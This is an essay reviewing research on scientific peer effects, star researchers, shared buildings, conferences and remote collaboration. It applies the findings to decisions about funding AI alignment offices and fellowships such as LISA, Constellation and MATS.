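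Waldinger's study is good evidence that strong colleagues did not make people write more, but weak evidence on whether they made people write better. 小野塚 (2012), in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese review of the published article, reproduces the main results. Waldinger estimates that if the average colleague in a physics department published one more paper a year, a physicist there would publish 0.054 fewer, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.12 fewer to 0.015 more. The upper limits for chemistry and mathematics are also below 0.03, so any benefit to the number of papers must have been tiny. The estimates for papers weighted by citations are much less precise. In mathematics, a one-unit rise in colleagues' weighted output could have raised a person's own by as much as 0.8, an enormous effect.

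Email cannot explain Waldinger's finding of zero effect, though it might explain the fading benefit that Kim, Morse and Zingales found in elite economics departments. The scientists Waldinger studied worked in the 1920s and 1930s, when contacting someone at another university meant writing a letter or taking a train, and they often did both.

They also wrote papers with people elsewhere, and losing a coauthor did reduce their output. In the 2009 draft, Waldinger estimated that losing a coauthor of average quality lowered a physicist's output by about 13 per cent and a chemist's by 16.5 per cent. Only coauthors from the previous four years mattered. The abstract of the published article no longer mentions coauthors, so these estimates deserve less trust than those for local colleagues. Coauthors also mattered in the research on star deaths, but there the American scientists who had not published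 with the star for years lost nearly as much output as recent coauthors did.

Other studies have found that academics do benefit from nearby colleagues. *Peer Effects in Academic Research*, by Bosquet, Combes and colleagues, uses a national contest in France that helps to decide where academics work, which makes their colleagues partly random. It shows that academics benefit from local colleagues in the same specialism, including those they don't write with, so the German result may not hold everywhere. Men gained a lot from male colleagues, while the benefit in every other combination of men and women was about half as large.

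Researchers who share a subject can also be rivals. Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992, and in *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran studied how those who stayed behind fared. Mathematicians benefited from strong peers when they worked with them directly, but those who only worked on the same topics mainly competed. This is consistent with the result for the American coauthors closest to the star, since all of them had collaborated with the star. This competition may help explain why outsiders tend to publish more in a subject after its star dies.

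### Newcomers depend more on who is nearby

The dismissals did do lasting harm to one group, doctoral students. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, studied those in mathematics at the same universities. He found that a one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality, roughly the step from an average department to one better than five in six, raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. It also raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points and the chance of ever being cited by 16.

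Losing the same colleagues could therefore affect a professor and a student very differently. Another abstract of *Peer Effects in Science* offers the explanation that young researchers do not yet belong to a professional network outside their university. A professor who gets stuck can write to a friend in another city, but a student may know nobody outside the building. Students also need more help from the people around them, such as someone to suggest a problem that is worth solving but feasible, and later to recommend them for a job. Established researchers have already had that help and keep what they learned from it when their teachers leave.

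The star deaths give some support to this. Younger coauthors lost more, and the loss was no longer distinguishable from zero for coauthors 25 years past their last degree. Azoulay and colleagues found that the star's former trainees lost no more than others, but these trainees already had faculty posts when the star died and may have got most of what they needed by then.

For alignment, this may be the most useful result, because so many people in the field are new to it. Someone on a three-month fellowship is closer to a doctoral student than to a professor, and often has no network. The fraction *r*, a person's output at a new centre relative to a hub, probably differs a lot between newcomers and experienced researchers. An experienced researcher with good collaborators might lose very little by moving from Berkeley to Denver, but a newcomer sent to a Denver office with no experienced researchers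 could lose a great deal.

The students Waldinger studied benefited from the quality of their own department, so newcomers might do well at a small centre with a few excellent supervisors, without all having to go to Berkeley. It is also unclear how much of the benefit depended on having the supervisor there in person. Students in 1930 had little choice but to learn from whoever was there, and Waldinger had no comparison group of students whose good supervisors were far away.

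### When a star arrives

Funders can help an institution hire a star, so evidence on hiring is more useful to them than evidence from deaths or purges. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) follows 140 evolutionary biology departments from 1980 to 2008 and compares those that hired a star with those that did not, before and after the star arrived.

After the star arrived, the department's output per scientist rose by 46 per cent. Most of the improvement came from later recruits, whose records were more than 64 per cent better than those of people who had joined before the star. The scientists who were already there did not become more productive on average. Those who worked on topics related to the star's became more productive, while those who worked on other things became less so.

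*Why Stars Matter*, an earlier 2014 draft by Agrawal and colleagues, used a larger set of 255 departments. Related incumbents gained 49 per cent, mostly in departments where the star wrote papers with new colleagues. The quality of unrelated recruits rose by 48 per cent and that of related recruits by 434 per cent. The last figure may be so large mostly because these departments had previously attracted few good people in the star's area. The two versions use different samples, so none of these numbers should be used directly in a plan, but the pattern is the same in both.

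A simple model explains why some incumbents could lose. Suppose a department with ten posts to fill over the next few years hires a star who works on the evolution of fish. Good fish biologists now want to come, and because the department wants the best applicants, it gives them seven of the posts. Someone already there who works on beetles may have learned a little from the star, but has fewer beetle researchers to talk to than they would have had otherwise.

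The model also predicts that a star will do more for a weaker department. If the star's work adds a share *s* to what the department already knows about a topic, and a one per cent increase in that local knowledge raises the output of people working on the topic by *e* per cent, their proportional gain is about

*s* × *e*.

If *e* is 0.2, a star who joins a department with little expertise on the topic might add 50 per cent to it, and colleagues would gain 10 per cent. In a leading department, the same star might add only 5 per cent, and colleagues would gain 1 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues did find the strongest effect on recruits outside the highest-ranked departments, in departments that their 2014 draft called "mid-ranked". A tenth famous researcher would probably change Constellation less than a first would change an office in Seattle.

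However, a department that hires a star may already have been improving, or a donor may have paid for both the star and a new building. In the 2014 draft, Agrawal and colleagues found no rise in output before the star came. They also controlled for changes in other departments at the same university, such as mathematics, and used an instrumental variable based on the number of stars elsewhere who had ties to the region and were at a career stage when they might move. The results held, but Agrawal and colleagues still advise caution about calling them causal. This evidence is weaker than that from the deaths and dismissals.

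Agrawal and colleagues also point out that if a department improves mainly by hiring people whom other departments would have hired, it gains at their expense, and science as a whole may gain nothing. In the formula *r* − *d* for the value of a new centre, *d* is close to one for these recruits, because nearly all of them would have been evolutionary biologists anyway.

Alignment could be different because it still draws many people from other fields. Suppose a leading alignment researcher moved to Montreal and attracted ten people. The field would gain little if they would otherwise have gone to Berkeley, but it could gain a lot if they were machine-learning researchers at Mila who had never thought of working on alignment. Nobody has measured which is more common, but a funder who pays for such a move could ask the recruits what they would have done otherwise.

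### Can stars still explain why some institutions are better?

Waldinger found that professors lost nothing measurable when excellent colleagues disappeared, and Agrawal and colleagues found no average gain for existing staff when one arrived. It is fair to wonder how stars can then account for two thirds of an institution's effect. The studies measure rather different things, however:

| Study | Event | Whose output or record | Who is left out |
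|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | a star dies | the star's coauthors, near and far | colleagues who never published with the star, current trainees |
| Waldinger | a department loses colleagues | scientists who stay | anyone hired later |
| Agrawal and colleagues | a star arrives | existing staff and new recruits | the departments that lose the recruits |
| Chandra and Xu | a scientist changes institution | the scientist who moves | those who never move |

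Colleagues may lose little when a star leaves even if they gained a lot from the star earlier, because they keep what they learned. For example, a colleague who learned a better way to run experiments still knows it after the star has gone. Studies of deaths and dismissals don't measure what people have already learned, and Azoulay and colleagues say that a full account would have to include the benefits while the star was alive.

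The scientists in Chandra and Xu's study also had some choice about where they went. Institutions usually hire people whose work fits with that of someone already there, so a typical mover may be more like the related incumbents in evolutionary biology, who gained, than like the average incumbent. Chandra and Xu also weighted papers by citations. Waldinger's estimates for citation-weighted output are too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit, so the two studies may not conflict on the measure they share.

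But the two thirds may also be too high. The earlier draft put the share far lower, and Chandra and Xu did not experimentally move stars between institutions. Agrawal and colleagues' results suggest how stars could get credit for other people's help. After a star arrives, better people apply, and ten years later the department is full of good colleagues. A scientist who then joins becomes more productive, but may learn mostly from those colleagues rather than the star. Waldinger, too, later found that the dismissals weakened departments for a long time by making it harder to recruit good scientists.

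If so, a star helps an institution mainly by attracting other people and by directly helping the few who work on the same problems. A senior interpretability researcher at LISA would do little for most people in the building, even those they saw often, but quite a lot for a handful of collaborators, some of whom might be in Singapore. The other tenants might still benefit in time, because the researcher's presence would lead good people to apply for desks.

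### When the star's employer keeps the work private

The scientists in these studies mostly worked at universities, where they could publish their findings and choose their collaborators. Many leading AI researchers now work for companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. Between 2001 and 2019, the share of these researchers who worked in industry rose from 48 to 68 per cent, but industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27 to 32 per cent.

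Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left a university for industry with similar researchers who moved from one university to another, because people who like to publish might just prefer universities. The two groups had been on similar paths before they moved. Three years after the move, those who went to industry published about 65 per cent fewer papers a year, relative to the others, and took out more than six times as many patents.

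Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found much the same with different data. They compared computer scientists who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM with others who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, those who joined the companies published 57 per cent less in total and 46 per cent less on AI. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of AI papers published by about 1,050 a year. They note that the estimate could be too high if researchers rush out papers to impress the companies before applying. Researchers have some reason to do this, because getting a first paper accepted at ICLR raised an author's chance of joining one of these firms by several percentage points.

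Counting papers may overstate the loss. The researchers who joined the six companies produced more of the most highly cited AI papers than before, and their most cited work declined only in other areas of computer science. They may have stopped writing up minor results while still publishing major ones. The first dataset ends in 2021 and the second in 2023, so both miss the latest changes in the industry. The six companies also do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, where many alignment researchers work.

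Neither group of economists measured what happened to the movers' old coauthors and colleagues. Akcigit and colleagues think that knowledge may spread less when firms control it, and the earlier studies suggest that people outside the firm would lose out. Outsiders learn from a star by reading papers, writing papers together and talking. An employer that restricts publication and outside collaboration cuts off the first two, and conversations are less useful if the star cannot discuss unpublished results. Colleagues inside the company can still learn in all three ways, which may partly explain why Jin and colleagues found that inventors benefit from others in their field at the same firm, but not from inventors elsewhere in the city.

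If a leading alignment researcher left the University of California, Berkeley, for a San Francisco company that allowed no outside collaboration, the Bay Area would have as many alignment researchers as before, and Moretti's measure of cluster size would not change. Yet the researcher's former coauthors, whether in Berkeley or Leeds, could lose much of what they would have lost if the researcher had died. Real companies are rarely this strict, and they have some reason to share alignment research, since a company worried about its competitors' models would want those models to be safe. But some of the work involves unreleased models, or methods that would also help rivals build better products. A newcomer who moves to San Francisco to be near such researchers may therefore find that those most worth learning from can't discuss their current work.

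## What does sharing a building change?

Sharing a building can make it easier for researchers who are free to discuss their work to find good collaborators and finish projects with them. For example, an interpretability researcher at LISA might have lunch with someone from another organisation who designs tests for deception, and discover that one of them has built a tool the other needs. If they start a project together, they can fix a bug at one screen instead of sending each other twenty messages.

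Sharing a building could increase collaboration by helping people find collaborators or by making it easier to work together. Anyone funding office space should want to know which matters more. If it is finding collaborators, people could spend a year or two in a hub and then go home. If it is working together, much of the benefit ends when they leave. Either effect would explain why new neighbours start to collaborate, so the informative cases are neighbours who separate. Their collaboration should survive the separation if the obstacle was finding each other, and fall if it was working together at a distance.

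### Finding someone to work with

Researchers often choose their neighbours, or a university puts people together because they work on similar things. The Jussieu campus in Paris had to stop doing this after the French government banned asbestos in public buildings in 1996. A separate public body cleared the campus section by section, moving laboratories wherever there was room, often at short notice. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) used these moves as a natural experiment and followed the laboratories' papers up to 2010. By then, 383 pairs of laboratories had come to share a building and 248 pairs had stopped sharing one.

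Joint research became 3.5 times as likely once two laboratories were in the same building, but it was still rare. In an average year only 0.4 per cent of all pairs published together, and sharing a building added about 1.5 percentage points. If all 383 pairs had begun sharing a building at once, five or six more would have published together each year. The increase did not begin until at least two years after the move. Collaboration had not been rising beforehand, so the laboratories probably hadn't arranged to be near people they already planned to work with. Where Catalini knew the floor as well as the building, the effect was about twice as large for laboratories on the same floor.

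Catalini also compared the keywords in the laboratories' earlier papers. Laboratories with similar interests had probably met at conferences or read each other's work, so they should have learned little about each other from a move. Dissimilar laboratories accounted for most of the increase. Their chance of collaborating in a given year rose by 1.8 percentage points, against 0.6 points for similar ones, which could be zero. This fits the idea that the main obstacle was the difficulty of finding collaborators, but the evidence is much weaker than for the overall increase. The 1.8-point rise is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

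Building moves at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a similar effect. *Spatial proximity matters* (Salazar Miranda and Claudel, 2021) studied the years from 2005 to 2015, when renovations and new buildings brought many pairs of researchers into the same building for the first time. Compared with pairs who never shared a building, these pairs wrote 0.8 more joint papers a year per hundred pairs in the year of the move, and 2.7 more three years later. The effect then levelled off at 1.85 five years after the move. At that rate, a researcher who gained a hundred new neighbours would coauthor nearly two more papers a year with them, compared with an average of about one coauthored paper a year for MIT researchers.

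That probably overstates what a typical researcher gains. A paper with ten authors at MIT counts once for each of their 45 pairs, so a single large team can raise the average a lot. The chance that a pair wrote anything together rose by only about 0.2 percentage points, so a hundred new neighbours would bring about 0.2 extra coauthors in a given year. Salazar Miranda and Claudel also compared each pair with itself over time, controlling for past collaboration. This reduced the long-run effect from 1.85 papers per hundred pairs to about 0.6. They think the results differ because the two methods give different weight to moves in different years.

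Results from the two campuses seem to conflict on who benefits. At MIT, pairs in the same field gained more from sharing a building than pairs in unrelated fields, whereas in Paris dissimilar laboratories gained more than similar ones. But "dissimilar" covers a narrower range in Paris, where the campus mostly housed scientists. A chemist and a physicist there might share few keywords, while MIT's unrelated fields could be as far apart as the humanities and physics. Perhaps neighbours benefit most when their fields are close enough for them to share a project but not so close that they would have met anyway. This would fit another result from MIT, where buildings with four to seven departments produced more collaboration than buildings with one to three.

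### What happens after they have met

When the asbestos work separated two laboratories, Catalini found no clear change in how likely they were to collaborate. He takes this as further evidence for search cost. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large drop in collaboration. In one model, separated pairs wrote an estimated 36 per cent fewer joint papers, with a 95 per cent interval from 66 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, while in the others the estimate was slightly positive. Laboratories with similar interests may well have collaborated less after separating, perhaps because some of their projects were only worth doing with someone next door.

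A laboratory that moved across the Jussieu campus was also still within walking distance. Clancy's *Proximity* reviews several citation studies that cover longer distances. Inventors who move to another city still receive extra citations from the place they left, mostly from people who worked with them or for the same organisation. Among mathematicians, distance has not affected who cites whom since about 2000, after accounting for who knows whom. These findings may not apply to collaboration, because citing an old colleague is much easier than writing a paper with one.

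How easily people could work together seems to have mattered more for the quality of joint work in Paris. In theory, people may try a mediocre idea with a neighbour that they wouldn't try with someone across town, which adds weak papers. They can also give a good idea more attention when they can easily meet, which adds excellent ones. Laboratories in the same building were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most cited quarter. They may also have produced more in the least cited quarter, but that increase could be chance, and Catalini could not count projects that failed before publication. After laboratories separated, fewer of their joint papers reached the top quarter. Someone who leaves Berkeley may therefore keep their collaborators, but their joint work may be somewhat worse.

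Sharing a building also affected the work laboratories did separately. Five or more years after two laboratories began sharing a building, the references they cited were about 20 per cent more similar, even excluding their joint papers. When laboratories separated, their references became less similar. Ideas evidently spread through a building, which is good for newcomers who want to learn but less good for a field that benefits from its members trying different things.

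Working more with neighbours doesn't necessarily increase total collaboration. During the moves, the share of the laboratories' campus coauthors who came from other laboratories in the same building rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the share from laboratories elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7, so the combined share fell. Disruption or worse neighbours than the laboratories would have chosen may explain some of this. Still, a researcher who has lunch with new people every day has less time for old collaborators, and a funder who counts only the new projects in an office would miss the older collaborations they replaced.

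### Who gains from feedback, and who gives it

Papers are a slow and crude measure of what people learn from their neighbours. Software firms keep a more detailed record, because engineers usually have to get written comments from colleagues before their code goes live. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2025) uses such records from a large American online retailer. Its headquarters had two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between the two, often because no desk near the team was free when someone new joined.

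In a revision of June 2026, Emanuel and colleagues report that engineers whose whole team sat in one building received 23.9 per cent more comments on their code than engineers on split teams. Their first version, from 2023, gave a gap of 22 per cent. Part of the gap may reflect other differences between the two kinds of team, since about 7 per cent remained when the offices closed in 2020 and everyone worked from home. After accounting for such differences, they estimate that sitting near teammates raised feedback by 18.3 per cent, or about one and a half comments on each piece of code. Comments from people outside the team did not change in the same way, so it is unlikely that engineers on single-building teams had simply been doing work that needed more comments.

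Working a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback as much as working in different states. If even one teammate was in the other building, the whole team usually held its daily meeting by video, and teammates who still shared a building exchanged 14.5 per cent less feedback than those on teams that were all in one building.

Young engineers and new arrivals gained most from sitting with their team. Women gained more than men, partly because they asked fewer people for comments when they couldn't ask in person. Engineers also seem to have learned from the comments. After the firm began asking for three days a week in the office, engineers whose teammates were in the same city became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on scattered teams, a large change given that only 3.5 per cent of all code changes caused one. Engineers who had sat with their team before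 the offices closed also wrote better code while everyone was at home and getting similar amounts of feedback.

Sitting with their team took up experienced engineers' time. Before the closures, those who did so made 0.76 fewer changes a month to the firm's main code than those on split teams, and a typical engineer made only about two. The difference disappeared when the offices closed and returned with the three-day rule. Under that rule, engineers of all levels on same-city teams made 11.7 per cent fewer changes than those on scattered teams, and the reduction was among experienced staff. One senior engineer who heard the results called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and worried that it was because she was mentoring less.

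The firm did not keep all of the benefit, either. While the offices were closed, other employers hired away 1.2 per cent of the engineers from single-building teams each month, compared with 0.9 per cent of those from split teams. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that better training had made the engineers from single-building teams more attractive to hire.

### What an alignment office might gain

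Nobody has studied an alignment office in this way, so applying these results to one is inference. Sharing a building should most help newcomers and people who haven't worked together before. Two established researchers at Constellation have probably read each other's posts and met at several conferences, much like the Paris laboratories that already worked on the same topics. A newcomer has met hardly anyone and may depend heavily on the people nearby, as doctoral students did in interwar Germany. Someone from a related field, such as a cryptographer or a neuroscientist, may also know few people in alignment, and may have more to offer them than someone who shares their background. An office that always has the same residents would run out of useful introductions sooner than one that regularly brings in new people.

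Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, ran an alignment office in Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023, and it estimated that 500 to 600 people used it. Ben, one of the staff who ran the office, thought that few new projects had come from collaborations there, except between people with a long history together. This is only an impression, and Lightcone closed the office mainly because it had come to doubt that the wider community was doing good. The office was also open for only 19 months, while collaborations in Paris took at least two years to appear in print. Alignment researchers often publish online within weeks, so they might not need as long, but a three-month visit may still be too short for many new partnerships.

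Mentors would bear much of the burden. Suppose a senior researcher loses a tenth of their own output by sitting with juniors who each produce half as much as the senior normally does. One junior would have to produce 20 per cent more to make up the loss. Five would each have to produce only 4 per cent more, on the optimistic assumption that helping five people takes no more of the mentor's time than helping one. A junior who improves this year should also still be better next year. But the mentor's employer loses output now, while the junior may go on to work for someone else. That is bad for the employer but fine for the field, provided the junior stays in it, so funders have a reason to pay for mentoring instead of expecting small organisations to provide it for free.

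Where people sit probably matters too. If the result from Paris holds at Constellation, people on different floors will collaborate less than people on the same floor. The evidence from the retailer's teams suggests that organisations should keep their own people together. Some of LISA's tenants work remotely for employers elsewhere. They won't sit near their teammates, so any benefit from the building would have to come mainly from the strangers they meet.

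### What shared offices have measured

Shared offices and training programmes have published some figures, but none includes a comparison group. The most detailed before-and-after data come from ARENA, a five-week course in machine-learning skills for AI safety, which surveyed the 26 people who completed its course at LISA in May and June 2026. On a ten-point scale, their average rating of their own skill rose from 3.7 to 6.4 for interpretability and from 3.7 to 7.3 for testing language models. They gave LISA's environment an average of 9.4 out of 10, although four people had trouble concentrating because it was so crowded.

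These scores can't isolate the effect of the building, because the participants were also taking an intensive course. They guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, which is the nearest thing in the data to a comparison. A real comparison matters because good outcomes among participants may not be due to the course. ARENA reports that six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety or alignment lined up by the end, but that all six had received their offers before the course started.

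LASR Labs, a research programme that works from LISA, says 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Constellation says in a job advertisement, *Program Coordinator*, that dozens of past participants have taken safety jobs at well-known organisations. But people who apply to such programmes want to work in the field, and many would have found a way in without them.

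MATS asked alumni in 2025 what they had gained, and 123 replied. They mentioned better research or technical skills most often (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Connections are closest to what a shared building might add, but people can also make them through a mentor or a joint project. MATS notes that the survey is not a controlled estimate and probably attracted its more successful alumni.

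In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, LISA promised regular analysis of its residents' impact, but it doesn't appear to have published any that compares them with people elsewhere. In a request for funding, it offered testimonials as evidence that researchers valued the place. It put the cost of a basic office at about $10,000 a year per researcher, and that of a full research fellowship at about $100,000. At those prices, office space is a better purchase than another fellow only if it raises a researcher's output by more than 10 per cent. The threshold is lower in practice because working elsewhere costs money too.

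Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. In 2026, about 600 applicants reached the final stage of selection for MATS, and about 120 received offers after mentors had ranked them. Comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out would show the effect of the whole fellowship, but not how much of it is due to sharing a building. To measure that, Constellation or LISA could assign some desks by lottery and count how many people started projects with the people seated next to them.

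## Can meetings and remote work replace living in the same city?

An engineer in Atlanta who cannot move to Berkeley could fly there for a week twice a year and work with people in Berkeley by video the rest of the time. A short visit might be enough to find collaborators, but the daily work would have to go well remotely.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

In 2012, Harvard's medical system offered $50,000 grants for medical imaging research, and anyone who wanted to apply had to attend an evening event first. Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues (2012), in *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration*, used the event as an experiment. Over three nights, they randomly assigned 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people, who spent 90 minutes looking at each other's posters and talking. Each application needed at least two people, but they could be people who had not met at the event.

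Being in the same room raised a pair's chance of applying together from 0.16 to 0.28 per cent, an increase of about 70 per cent. The published version, *A field experiment on search costs and the formation of scientific collaborations* (2017), puts the increase at 75 per cent. The absolute effect was small. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about 11 would have done so anyway, so the three evenings produced roughly eight extra partnerships. The simplest estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Still, the effect seems large for one evening, since 90 minutes in the same room appears to have raised a pair's chances about a third as much as working in the same hospital.

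All these researchers already worked near each other, but living in the same city evidently hadn't been enough for them to meet. A hub may therefore need organised meetings as much as a distributed network does. But the experiment can't show whether people who meet once and then fly home to different cities would finish a project. It also measured funding applications, not research.

Pairs gained more from sharing a room if they worked on the same clinical area or had published together before. Boudreau and colleagues advise caution about these differences, since each depends on a handful of the 19 pairs. *Engineering serendipity* (Guinan, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up of the same event, found that scientists learned more from each other when they had some interests in common, but might see each other as competitors when they worked in the same field. This fits the pattern at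 the Paris and MIT campuses, where the best neighbours seemed to be people whose fields were close but not too close.

Without a control group, people can easily overrate such events. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* tested five-day workshops meant to help early-career medical researchers form teams across disciplines. The workshops produced 12 new teams, seven of which won pilot funding, and most participants expected their work to benefit. But when the researchers compared participants with people randomly assigned to no workshop, they found only modest evidence of benefit. Counting the projects started at an alignment retreat could easily overstate the retreat's effect in the same way.

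### A week at a conference

Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied longer meetings of people from different cities. At a Gordon Research Conference, 80 to 150 scientists from one specialty spend a week together at a remote site, with no parallel sessions and time set aside for informal activities. Chai and Freeman matched the 1,254 participants in 15 of these conferences, all in biology and from the early 1990s, with scientists who worked on similar topics and had similar records but had not attended.

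Attending the conference changed whom people collaborated with, but did not clearly change how much they collaborated in total. About a fifth of the participants who had never written with anyone else there went on to do so. Chai and Freeman estimate that attending raised collaboration with other participants by 9.4 per cent for this group, and by 19.5 per cent for people who already had a coauthor there. The first group started from zero, but Chai and Freeman added one to each count before taking logarithms, so 9.4 per cent means roughly 0.09 extra collaborations per person each year.

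People who go to conferences may already be looking for collaborators, and matching cannot remove that difference. Chai and Freeman therefore used three instrumental variables to predict who would attend: distance from the venue, years of experience, and how closely a scientist's profile resembled the average participant's. But these variables probably affect collaboration in other ways too. For example, experienced scientists may need fewer new coauthors whether or not they attend. For people with no earlier coauthor at the conference, the estimated increase is 9.4 per cent with the instruments and more than tenfold without them. Conferences very likely create some collaborations, but it is hard to say how many.

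Among attendees, scientists within ten years of their first paper were 64 per cent more likely than senior ones to form collaborations with other participants. Newcomers also gained most from colleagues at the online retailer and in interwar Germany, so the finding that early-career scientists benefit more is easier to believe than the exact figures. A week at one of these conferences cost about $1,000, including meals and lodging but not flights, which is a tenth of what LISA says a desk costs for a year.

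Catalini, who studied the Paris laboratories, also worked on a study of how a low-cost airline's new routes affected scientific collaboration. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018), the number of collaborations rose by 50 per cent after the airline arrived. The airline's choice of routes probably had little to do with which scientists wanted to work together, so this is better causal evidence than a comparison of people who travel with people who don't. It suggests that cheaper travel could help scientists who live apart work together more, even when they already have email and telephones.

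### What the pandemic can tell us

Between visits, people in different cities have to work remotely. The pandemic made nearly everyone try this at once, and Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, looked for its effects in 1.6 million preprints from 2000 to 2023. After 2021, the distance between coauthors' institutions rose sharply, and a growing share of collaborations involved more than one institution. They call this a rise in cross-border partnerships, although they measured distance, not border crossings. The number of citations a preprint received in its first year had been rising slowly until 2020, but then began to fall, even when they excluded papers about Covid. They suggest that researchers had lost the unplanned conversations that make work better.

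This is possible, but two trends that happen at about the same time are weak evidence that one caused the other. There was no comparison group of universities that stayed open, and closed laboratories, closed schools and widespread illness could each have made papers worse in those years. If distance was the cause, papers by widely separated teams should have lost more citations than papers by people in one building. Venturini and colleagues did not test this. They plotted citations against distance, and the most cited papers seemed to come from teams whose members were an intermediate distance apart. Physics World's *Remote work expands collaboration networks but reduces research impact, study suggests* instead reports that citations generally fall as distance increases.

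One year is also a short time to judge a paper, especially one with an unfamiliar idea that others take a while to pick up. The results for citations over two years looked similar, but the citation data ended in 2024, before preprints from 2023 had been out for two full years.

Lingfei Wu, a social scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Physics World that the fall in citations surprised him. In his own research, distant teams had produced more cited but less innovative work.

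### Do distant teams have fewer new ideas?

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) compared teams whose members all worked in one city with teams spread over two or more, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents. The city is the right level of comparison for choosing between hubs and a distributed network, because two people at different institutions in London count as being together.

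They measured new ideas with a disruption score. Suppose that *a* later papers cite a given paper but none of its references, *b* cite the paper and at least one of its references, and *c* cite only the references. The score is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *c*).

If a paper makes earlier work unnecessary, people stop citing that work and *D* is close to 1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome, a major achievement that built on existing methods, scores slightly below zero.

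Among papers by teams in one city, 28 per cent had a positive score, against 22 per cent for teams whose members were on average more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of this gap has little to do with distance. Remote teams are larger and more recent, and both go with lower scores. The gap between all remote teams and all local ones is 4.8 percentage points. When Lin and colleagues controlled for such differences and compared papers by the same authors, it shrank to 0.9 points, with 19.5 per cent for remote teams and 20.4 per cent for local ones. If papers by remote teams had no other disadvantage, and people wrote as many of them, the fraction *r* would be about 0.96 by this measure.

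Even the remaining gap may not be an effect of distance. Comparing each scientist's remote and local work doesn't rule out differences between the projects, and the project may determine the team. Someone trying out an odd idea might start with the methods and people at hand, while someone extending an established technique knows which specialist to email. Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023) reports a similar objection from the journalist John Timmer.

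The score also makes the same discovery look less disruptive when the paper has a longer reference list. Suppose that each later paper has a 5 per cent chance of citing any one of a paper's references. A later paper will avoid all of them 60 per cent of the time if there are ten references, but only 13 per cent of the time if there are 40. Earlier researchers had used the score to argue that small teams are more disruptive, but large teams also cite more references. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) made the reference lists comparable and found that large teams were more disruptive. They also found that the standard score ranked papers behind *Science* magazine's Breakthroughs of the Year below an ordinary paper about three times in four.

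Huang and Xie did not study distance, so their result doesn't show that remote teams are better. But Lin and colleagues controlled for team size and not for the number of references. If distant teams write longer reference lists, some of the 0.9 points could come from how the score is calculated. Lin and colleagues' second measure, whether a paper introduced a new scientific concept, avoids this problem. Local teams did so in 0.40 per cent of papers and remote teams in 0.32 per cent. This supports their conclusion, though the comparison does not adjust for who the authors were.

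Short citation windows could bias the result in the other direction. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), by researchers behind the original finding about small teams, argues that a paper's disruption score settles only when people stop citing it, and that measuring too early makes large teams look more disruptive than they are. Remote teams are larger on average and more common in recent years, so early measurement may have inflated their scores in data that end in 2020.

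The period studied matters even more for a result that seems to contradict the *Nature* paper. In *Disrupting Science* (2022), Chen, Frey and Presidente followed groups of authors who published together both before and after one of them moved to another institution. This is a better comparison because the people stay the same. On average, a team's chance of producing work in the most disruptive tenth fell by 0.6 percentage points, from about 10 per cent, after one member moved. But the drop disappeared in the 2010s, and after 2015 teams did slightly better when apart. Chen and colleagues credit tools such as Zoom, Slack and shared documents, and found a smaller drop where more people had broadband.

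If Chen and colleagues are right, much of the older evidence about distance is out of date. However, papers published after 2015 had at most five years to collect citations, which is early for this score. Chen and colleagues compared papers from the same field and year, so the short window would mislead them only if people cite distributed teams' work in a different pattern over time. They also classified teams by institution, so a team split between University College London and Imperial College counts as distributed even though its members can easily meet in person. Lin and colleagues found that the penalty shrank after 2000 but did not disappear. Together, these studies suggest that distance used to carry a small penalty, but leave it uncertain whether it still does.

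### Who gets to think of the idea

The clearer result is that scientists were less likely to help conceive the research when their team was remote. Lin and colleagues collected statements of each author's contributions from 89,575 papers. The same scientists helped to conceive the research in 63 per cent of cases when the team was local and 51 per cent when it was remote, but were about as likely to perform experiments in both. Among pairs who had worked together both in one city and apart, the chance that both had helped to conceive the research was 33.5 per cent when together and 28.3 per cent when apart.

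The difference between local and remote teams was largest when one author was famous and the other little known. In local teams, the chance that two authors had conceived the research together was about 34 per cent, however different their citation counts. In remote teams, it was 33 per cent for authors with equal citation counts but 23 per cent for those whose counts differed most. A newcomer who joins a project from another city may therefore run the experiments without learning how to choose them. Part of the difference is probably because many local pairs are students and their supervisors, who would talk about ideas wherever they lived.

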